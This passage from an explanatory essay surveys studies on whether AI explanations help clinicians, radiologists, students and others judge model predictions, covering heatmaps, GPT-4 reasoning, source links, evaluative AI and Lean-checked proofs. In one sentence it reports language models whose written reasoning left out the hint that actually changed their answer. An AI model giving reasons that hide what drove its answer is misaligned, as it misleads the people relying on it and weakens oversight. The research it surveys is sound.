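The heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost when using the biased models. Healthcare Dive, a news site, reports that this difference was not statistically significant. Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice the problem because the heatmaps for the biased models highlighted areas unrelated to the illness. For the model that relied on age, these included bones, whose density changes with age.

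The students who saw LIME's explanations of the wolf classifier were much better at finding its fault, but they knew some machine learning and were asked to judge the classifier itself. The clinicians had to diagnose one patient at a time. Nearly 67% of them did not know that a model could be systematically biased, so they may not have realised that a highlighted bone was a reason to doubt the prediction. A surgeon with one patient and one heatmap is in much the same position as these clinicians, though training might help her.

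Explanations helped radiologists in a different test. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for signs of disease in the lungs on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on diseased and healthy cases, was 79.1% for those who saw only the model's predictions and 83.8% for those who also saw explanations. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the explanations seem to have helped by reducing false alarms.

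### Radiologists and written reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, April 2026) reports the most encouraging result from a medical study. In the experiment, 101 American radiologists diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and CT or MRI images, which gave 2,020 assessments. The radiologists were randomly assigned to four groups. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in different formats.

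| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning and a diagnosis | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

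(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.)

Only the group with step-by-step reasoning was significantly more accurate than the group without AI. It was also 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw only a diagnosis, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 14.2 points. The groups were small, with 23 to 30 radiologists each.

Part of the advantage came from better diagnoses. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it did not. A radiologist who copied its diagnoses would therefore have scored five percentage points higher with the reasoning, even without reading it.

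Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the diagnosis in two ways. When they adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the reasoning group still did better. When they kept only the patients for whom all the formats were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the reasoning and 89.6% with a bare diagnosis, but the difference was not statistically significant. The second comparison is easier to interpret, but it may have missed a real benefit because it uses fewer patients and leaves out those for whom the AI's help varied most.

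Spitzer and colleagues think GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists recognise its mistakes, but their figures support this only in comparison with radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed 30% of wrong diagnoses, no better than the 25% to 31% for those who saw a bare diagnosis. When GPT-4 was right, those shown the reasoning followed it 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 81% to 90% for those shown a bare diagnosis. Compared with a bare diagnosis, the reasoning therefore seems to have made radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses but no better at rejecting wrong ones.

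Accepting more advice was a good policy in this experiment because GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so Bansal and colleagues' objection to earlier studies applies here too. The list of five diagnoses was slightly longer than the reasoning but helped less, which shows that a longer answer is not enough by itself. Radiologists who saw the list usually followed the advice when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes people less likely to consider diagnoses outside it.

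The two clinical studies conflict less than they seem to. Jabbour and colleagues reported results for biased models separately, while Spitzer and colleagues' main result averages over a model that was right about most patients. In the JAMA study, explanations also helped slightly when clinicians used the standard model, increasing the gain in accuracy from 2.9 points to 4.4. The format of the explanation may matter too. A radiologist can check a written claim about a lesion against the image, but a heatmap shows only which area affected the prediction, not how.

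But written reasoning might be worse than a heatmap at revealing a bias. The heatmaps highlighted the bones, though few clinicians drew the right conclusion. A language model that relied on a patient's age might write only about cloudy lungs, just as models in the hint tests often left out the hint that had changed their answer. Neither study tested whether radiologists could detect a systematic bias from written reasoning.

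### Feeling surer without being right more often

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, the first of which separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of an explanation of that answer. In it, 27 students worked on visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either a heatmap or text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could change their answer at each stage.

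| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved students' accuracy without raising their confidence. The explanation raised their confidence slightly, which was unwarranted because it did not improve their accuracy. In a second experiment on such puzzles, with 100 students, students with any form of AI help did much better than those without it, but no kind of explanation helped significantly more than the answer alone.

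In the third experiment, by contrast, explanations helped. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten LSAT questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. Students who saw only the answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw ChatGPT-5's explanations got 72.5%. The students who saw explanations accepted more of the right answers (89% compared with 63%) and corrected more of the wrong ones (48% compared with 28%). They were also more accurate than ChatGPT-5 alone, which Bansal and colleagues regard as the real test of whether a person and a model work well together.

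Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a written problem because a reader can compare each step of the argument with the text. An explanation of a visual puzzle has to describe shapes in words, which the reader must turn back into a picture. The experiments also used different models, so the type of problem may not be the only reason for the difference. Each LSAT group had only 20 students, and the students still failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

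A much larger LSAT study did not find this benefit. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, May 2026), 559 people each answered ten questions with an AI's help. One group saw only the AI's answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw its full reasoning, with the final answer hidden behind a button. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was right half the time.

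| | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Everyone greatly overestimated how well they had done. The summaries raised trust but not accuracy, and people who saw the full reasoning did worse without noticing. The full reasoning came from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5 shows only summaries. The drop in accuracy may therefore come from that model's writing style or the hidden answers rather than the length of the reasoning.

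Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. These ratings barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC between 0.56 and 0.59 in the three groups. Reading the AI's reasoning did not improve this. A person who relies on how sure she feels to decide when to override a model would therefore often decide wrongly.

Fernandes and colleagues' summaries described how the model had reasoned, whereas Cohen and colleagues' explanations argued for an answer. This may partly explain the different results, as may the small groups in Cohen and colleagues' study. Bansal and colleagues' arguments for LSAT answers also gave no benefit, although a person wrote them and they accompanied a much older model.

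### Persuasive wording and missing steps

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the most persuasive explanations are the most dangerous. Its 320 participants predicted either incomes from census data or whether a student would pass a course. All of them saw GPT-4o's predictions, and some also saw explanations that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

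None of the explanations changed accuracy by a meaningful amount. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with no explanation. Extremely persuasive explanations did not significantly increase how often people followed the AI, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. In a further, unplanned analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Marusich and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and others, in which people given explanations tended to overestimate how accurate language models were.

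One reason may be that readers overlook gaps in an argument. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture, a description of a situation, and an AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable. In most cases, the researchers had removed an important step from the reasoning, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They then asked the participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

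| Reasoning | Share of people who reported an error | Trust in the AI (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

When a step was omitted from the reasoning, 39.4% of people reported an error. That figure probably overstates how many noticed the gap, because 15.5% reported errors in reasoning that had none. Some participants may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state, which would be a reasonable way to read most arguments. Omissions were also the most common fault the researchers found in the ordinary reasoning of six AI models.

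Confident wording made errors harder to notice. People reported an error 50.4% of the time when the reasoning used words such as "might" and "perhaps", but 40.5% of the time when it used words such as "definitely" and "clearly". Their trust in the AI hardly changed, so asking only about trust would have missed the effect.

People who missed a planted error in the AI's reasoning trusted the AI about as much as people who read sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23), while those who noticed an error trusted it much less (1.99). This does not prove that noticing an error lowered their trust, because some people may have disagreed with the AI's moral judgement first and then looked for flaws in its reasoning. A surgeon who already suspects the disease has little reason to look for gaps in reasoning that supports her suspicion.

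### How far the results apply to a surgeon

In most of these experiments, explanations changed how often people agreed with a model more than how well they could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment is the clearest exception. Explanations often made people more confident or trusting without making them more accurate, so asking doctors whether they like an explanation tool is a poor way for a hospital to judge it.

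The clinicians in these studies worked from written cases and images, so a wrong diagnosis harmed nobody. They also could not examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague to look at the scan. A surgeon about to operate has stronger reasons to check an explanation and more ways to do it, though she may have less time. Most of the other participants were students or online workers with no special knowledge of the task. Expertise may help, but the clinicians in the JAMA study still followed biased predictions.

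The models are also old by late 2026 standards. Several studies used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and even GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest. Marusich and colleagues generated explanations with newer models and found them similar enough to expect much the same results. But newer models make fewer mistakes, which changes the balance between the benefit of accepting right answers and the harm of accepting wrong ones. In several of these experiments, the AI was wrong 40% to 50% of the time, so participants had good reason to stay alert. A surgeon whose model is wrong about one patient in 50 might stop checking its explanations long before she sees a mistake.

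A hospital could study how explanations affect its own doctors' decisions by comparing doctors who see them with doctors who see only a prediction and its confidence. It should report the results separately for right and wrong predictions, because explanations can improve decisions overall but make them worse when the model is wrong. If the model is wrong for 2% of patients, a trial of 1,000 patients would include only about 20 wrong predictions, too few to measure anything but a very large effect. The hospital would need to include many more patients or add past cases that the model got wrong.

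## Explanations a user can check

Fok and Weld think an explanation helps a person make a decision if it lets them check whether the model's answer is correct. In their view, this is why explanations improve decisions in some experiments but not in others.

1. A person and a model can do better together than either could alone only if the person can tell, at least some of the time, which of the model's answers are right.
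2. To tell this from an explanation, the person must be able to use it to verify the answer.
3. Verifying is worthwhile only if it takes less effort than solving the problem without the model.
4. An explanation therefore improves joint decisions to the extent that it makes verification cheap.
5. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which seldom makes the answer easier to verify.
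6. So most explanations do not improve joint decisions.

Some algebra makes the third premise more exact. Suppose a problem takes time t to solve, an answer takes time c to check, and the model is right with probability p. Someone who checks every answer, and solves the problem herself when the answer is wrong, spends c + (1 − p)t on average, which is less than t if c < pt. If solving takes ten minutes and the model is right 90% of the time, checking saves time if it takes less than nine minutes.

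When checking is easy and reliable, even a poor model is useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who can identify 80% of a set of images on her own and has help from a model that identifies only 10%. If she can always tell when the model is right, she accepts those answers and works out the rest herself. Her accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82.

### A maze and a film review

Suppose someone has to decide whether there is a way through a maze. A model answers yes and draws a path. Searching a large maze takes a long time, but anyone can follow a line and see whether it crosses a wall. If it doesn't, the answer is right, however the model found it. If it does, the answer could still be right, because another route may be open.

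A small change to the question can make the same explanation useless. If the maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest, a path to one exit doesn't show how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help. The person could then compare the three lengths, though she would still have to trust that no shorter paths exist.

Their second example is a film review that praises the special effects and the theme but ends by calling the film terrible. A model labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words may have led to the label, but a reader can't tell from them whether the label is right. She has to read the whole review, which is the task the model was supposed to save her. By contrast, if the question is where Einstein was born, she can check the answer by reading one highlighted sentence from a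 trusted encyclopedia.

Highlights can still expose an error if they fall somewhere absurd, such as outside the lung in a cancer scan. Fok and Weld give two reasons this seldom helps. Models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible, as with the film review. And an answer with a bad reason may still be right, so a doctor who notices the misplaced highlight has to diagnose the patient from scratch.

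Fok and Weld sorted 29 tests of explanations from earlier papers by whether the explanation let people verify the model's answer. It did in five tests, and in all five the person and the model together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tests, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the model's answer and confidence.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted the explanations. They classed written arguments about LSAT questions as impossible to verify, yet Cohen and colleagues later found that such arguments helped students considerably. To test the theory fairly, researchers need to measure how hard an explanation is to check without knowing whether it helped.

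### Whether checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people who accept wrong advice often choose to do so, weighing the costs and benefits of engaging with the task against those of relying on the AI. In a series of experiments, participants looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI while the researchers varied these costs and benefits, including the effort involved. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers in some conditions, contrary to the common finding that they make no difference.

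This theory predicts that people will check accurate models less. Suppose a wrong answer causes someone ten minutes of trouble. If the model is wrong one time in five, checking prevents an average of two minutes of trouble per answer. If it is wrong one time in 50, checking prevents only 12 seconds, so a sensible person might stop checking. A surgeon has far more to lose from a wrong answer, so she has good reason to check even when errors are rare.

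### Sources and documents

Links to sources are the most familiar way to help users check an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans difficult yes-or-no questions, along with answers from a fictional language model called Theta that was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to real and mostly accurate web pages, and some with both.

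| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta's right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with Theta's wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Participants' overall accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as an aid to checking should. However, the best choice depends on how accurate the model is. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, they would have been 74% accurate with explanations and sources together and 69% accurate with sources alone.

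Participants opened a source about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never did. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. The difference may arise because careful people are more likely to click. Some participants also said that links made an answer more credible, so fake or irrelevant links might mislead people who never open them.

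People look at evidence more often when it is close at hand. In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues' *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. On the same page, they could click to open two documents that the AI had used. For each claim, they chose between using the verdict and doing more research. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents every time, and only three people opened neither. Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones.

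These results look much better than those for Theta, but the tasks differed. Everyone in the second experiment also had the documents, so it can't show how much the documents improved decisions. It does show that an explanation can take the place of checking, since 83% of participants who saw no explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one.

### Reasons tied to the question

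Sometimes the question already contains the evidence a user needs to check an explanation. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, May 2026), 23 experienced trivia players competed in teams with 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team first answered alone, then saw two AI systems' answers, confidence and explanations before giving a final answer.

One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. The wrong answer had the higher confidence, but anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can easily check the reasoning and see that the midpoint is 7, which is nitrogen.

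Teams switched from wrong answers to right ones 12% more often when an explanation cited particular clues from the question. The explanations were not randomly assigned, so the systems may have cited clues more often on questions where their answers were easier to recognise as right. Overall, teams were right 42.8% of the time alone and 81.7% after seeing the AI answers, which is higher than the 77.6% that someone would have scored by picking a correct AI answer whenever there was one.

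Users may not check a clue even when an explanation cites it. Gor and colleagues compared the explanations that players chose with those that were correct. Quotation marks were a good predictor of which explanations players chose, while understanding of the question and coherent reasoning were better predictors of which were correct. Only the use of evidence from the question was a leading predictor of both.

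### Contradictions

A contradiction is one of the easiest things to check, because the reader needs only the text. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half.

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way, and none of the 12 for right answers did. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so they may have differed from the others in other ways. Most people still accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find contradictions and highlight them. This would catch some errors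 but miss false explanations that are consistent.

### Splitting the advice

A model that uses several kinds of evidence can give a separate verdict for each. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (November 2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. Everyone saw GPT-5.1's overall verdict. Some also saw one verdict based only on the photographs and another based only on the specifications, and some saw written explanations. Separate verdicts seem a promising way to help people check a prediction, because someone who knows cars could look harder at a listing where the two conflicted.

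| What the researchers added | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |
| Explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |

The separate verdicts made people more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, and did not significantly improve their accuracy. Explanations did improve accuracy, because people followed the AI more often and it was right 75% of the time. They did not help people find errors. People overrode wrong advice slightly less often when they had explanations, though that difference could be due to chance. Even the group with both additions averaged only 66.9% accuracy, so every group would have done better on average by always following the AI.

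The separate verdicts had an effect only when they agreed with each other. In those cases, people overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% when they saw only the overall verdict. Agreement was not evidence that the advice was right, because both verdicts came from the same model and the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether the verdicts agreed or not. Participants could not have known this, and in ordinary life agreement between two sources often is evidence. Mishra and colleagues connect their result with Fok and Weld's argument, because the extra verdicts gave participants more information about the AI but not about the car.

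### Explaining why the model is unsure

An explanation could also show the reader what makes an answer doubtful. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, a method for models that compare a claim with several documents.

1. Compute the model's uncertainty from the probabilities it gives to the possible verdicts. The measure is entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one verdict has all the probability and highest when all are equally likely.
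2. Use the model's attention to find pairs of passages that mattered to the verdict, such as a sentence in the claim and one in a document.
3. Have a language model label each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. Have the original model explain its uncertainty with reference to the three most important pairs.

If two documents disagree about a date, for example, the reader learns which sentences to compare. To test faithfulness, the researchers inserted random words into the text and checked whether the explanations mentioned the words that changed the model's uncertainty most. The best version of CLUE had very weak correlations, between 0.02 and 0.10, though ordinary prompting did worse, with negative correlations.

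Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, two from versions of CLUE and one from ordinary prompting. A CLUE explanation ranked first for overall quality 68% of the time, barely above the 67% expected by chance when two of the three explanations come from CLUE. For helpfulness, a CLUE explanation ranked first 73% of the time.

The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes both the method and an experiment by Warren and colleagues that tested whether such explanations change decisions. Participants who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty relied on 32.1% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 39.5% for those who saw an explanation of its verdict and 35.5% for those who saw only the verdict and a confidence score. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people relied on the AI. Warren and colleagues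 suggest that access to the documents made up for the differences. An explanation of uncertainty might matter more when people have 50 documents and no time to open them all.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that a system should often present evidence for and against each option and let the person decide, rather than recommend one. Miller calls this evaluative AI. The person has no recommendation to accept without thinking and can check each piece of evidence separately.

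One way to present the evidence is a score called the weight of evidence. For a finding e and a hypothesis h, it is

log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

Suppose 60% of patients with the disease the surgeon suspects have a mass with irregular edges, compared with 15% of patients without it. The ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm, 1.39, is the weight irregular edges add in favour of the disease. A finding that is more common in patients without the disease has a negative weight. The surgeon can check on the scan that the edges are irregular, but she has to trust the records behind the ratio.

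*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach in experiments. Participants made more accurate decisions than those who received a recommendation, and they relied less on the AI. They also rejected good advice slightly more often. But in Bansal and colleagues' earlier experiment, evidence for both possible answers did not improve accuracy, so the benefit may depend on the task or on how the system presents the evidence.

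Weighing evidence takes more effort than reading a recommendation, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that people may prefer the recommendation. The paper recommends evaluative AI for important decisions by experts who have time to consider the alternatives. Miller accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made in large numbers.

### Proofs that a computer can check

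A formal proof is the extreme case of a checkable explanation. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. As with the maze, the answer may be extremely hard to find but can be checked mechanically, and here no person has to do the checking.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus. InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026) reports that the models produced the proof on 18 October, that a Lean version followed the next day, and that OpenAI has published both. To trust the proof, nobody needs to know how the models found it, how often they make mistakes or how confident they were. A proof from a far less reliable model would be just as convincing if Lean accepted it. Scientific American wrote of another OpenAI proof, about the equations of fluid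 flow, that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove the famous open conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number. The statement is then easy to prove, since any such even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof, but the original conjecture would remain open. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes the same point about a proof in computer science.

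Reading a theorem's statement is usually much less work than reading its proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release that lists its twelve main formal statements and the axioms each one uses. Someone who wants to know what the release proves can read those twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

The reader also needs to check how much the formal statement covers. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture implies that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure. OpenAI disproved it in December 2026. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one exception exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The accompanying papers also argue that infinitely many exceptions exist, which the Lean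 proof does not establish.

Mathematicians usually want to know why a result is true as well as whether it is. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that one AI-written paper buries its main idea and says the Lean proof gives him no understanding. A person who only needs to rely on the result doesn't need that understanding.

### When checking fails

A surgeon's evidence is never as conclusive as a Lean proof, and some predictions can't be verified before someone has to act on them. No explanation can show a lender today whether a borrower will repay next year. Fok and Weld accept this limit on explanations. For such forecasts, people have to rely on calibration and a track record with similar cases. The surgeon may be able to check her prediction, because the patient either has the disease now or doesn't, and a biopsy or a second scan might show which.

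Checking can also take as long as doing the task yourself. If a model summarises a patient's 300-page file and cites a page for each statement, a doctor can quickly check those statements. But to check that the summary leaves out nothing important, she has to read the whole file.

Even an expert may be wrong when she checks an explanation. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (September 2026) reviewed the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test written by experts. It traced 98 rejected questions to 86 errors in the test, four in the grading and eight by the model.

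An imperfect check of a very good model can add more errors than it removes. Suppose a model is right about 980 of 1,000 patients. A doctor's check catches 80% of the model's errors but also rejects 5% of its right answers, so she rejects 16 wrong answers and 49 right ones. If she replaces every rejected answer with its opposite, she ends up with 53 errors instead of 20. When an answer fails her check, she should order another test or ask a colleague before overriding the model.

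### A good reason that is not the model's

An explanation can support an answer without being the reason the model gave it. Fok and Weld think this matters little for a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards, and the justification is still useful if others can check it. A path drawn through a maze proves that there is a way through even if the model guessed. The argument is good when the check settles whether the answer is right.

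Most checks in medicine don't settle whether a prediction is correct. Suppose 20% of patients like the surgeon's have the disease, so the odds are 1 to 4. The model predicts an 80% chance of disease and explains that the mass has irregular edges. She looks at the scan and agrees. Irregular edges are four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it, so the odds rise to 1 to 1. The explanation she verified therefore supports a probability of 50%, not the model's 80%.

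She has not checked whatever justifies the remaining 30 percentage points. She may be right to trust the higher number if the model also detected a faint sign elsewhere in the scan, but she may be wrong to if it used the type of scanner. The explanation may also have left out a finding that counts against the disease, since a model can usually produce a true statement that supports its answer.

Even when a check settles the question, how the model actually reached its prediction still matters to a developer looking for a fault or a borrower contesting a refusal.
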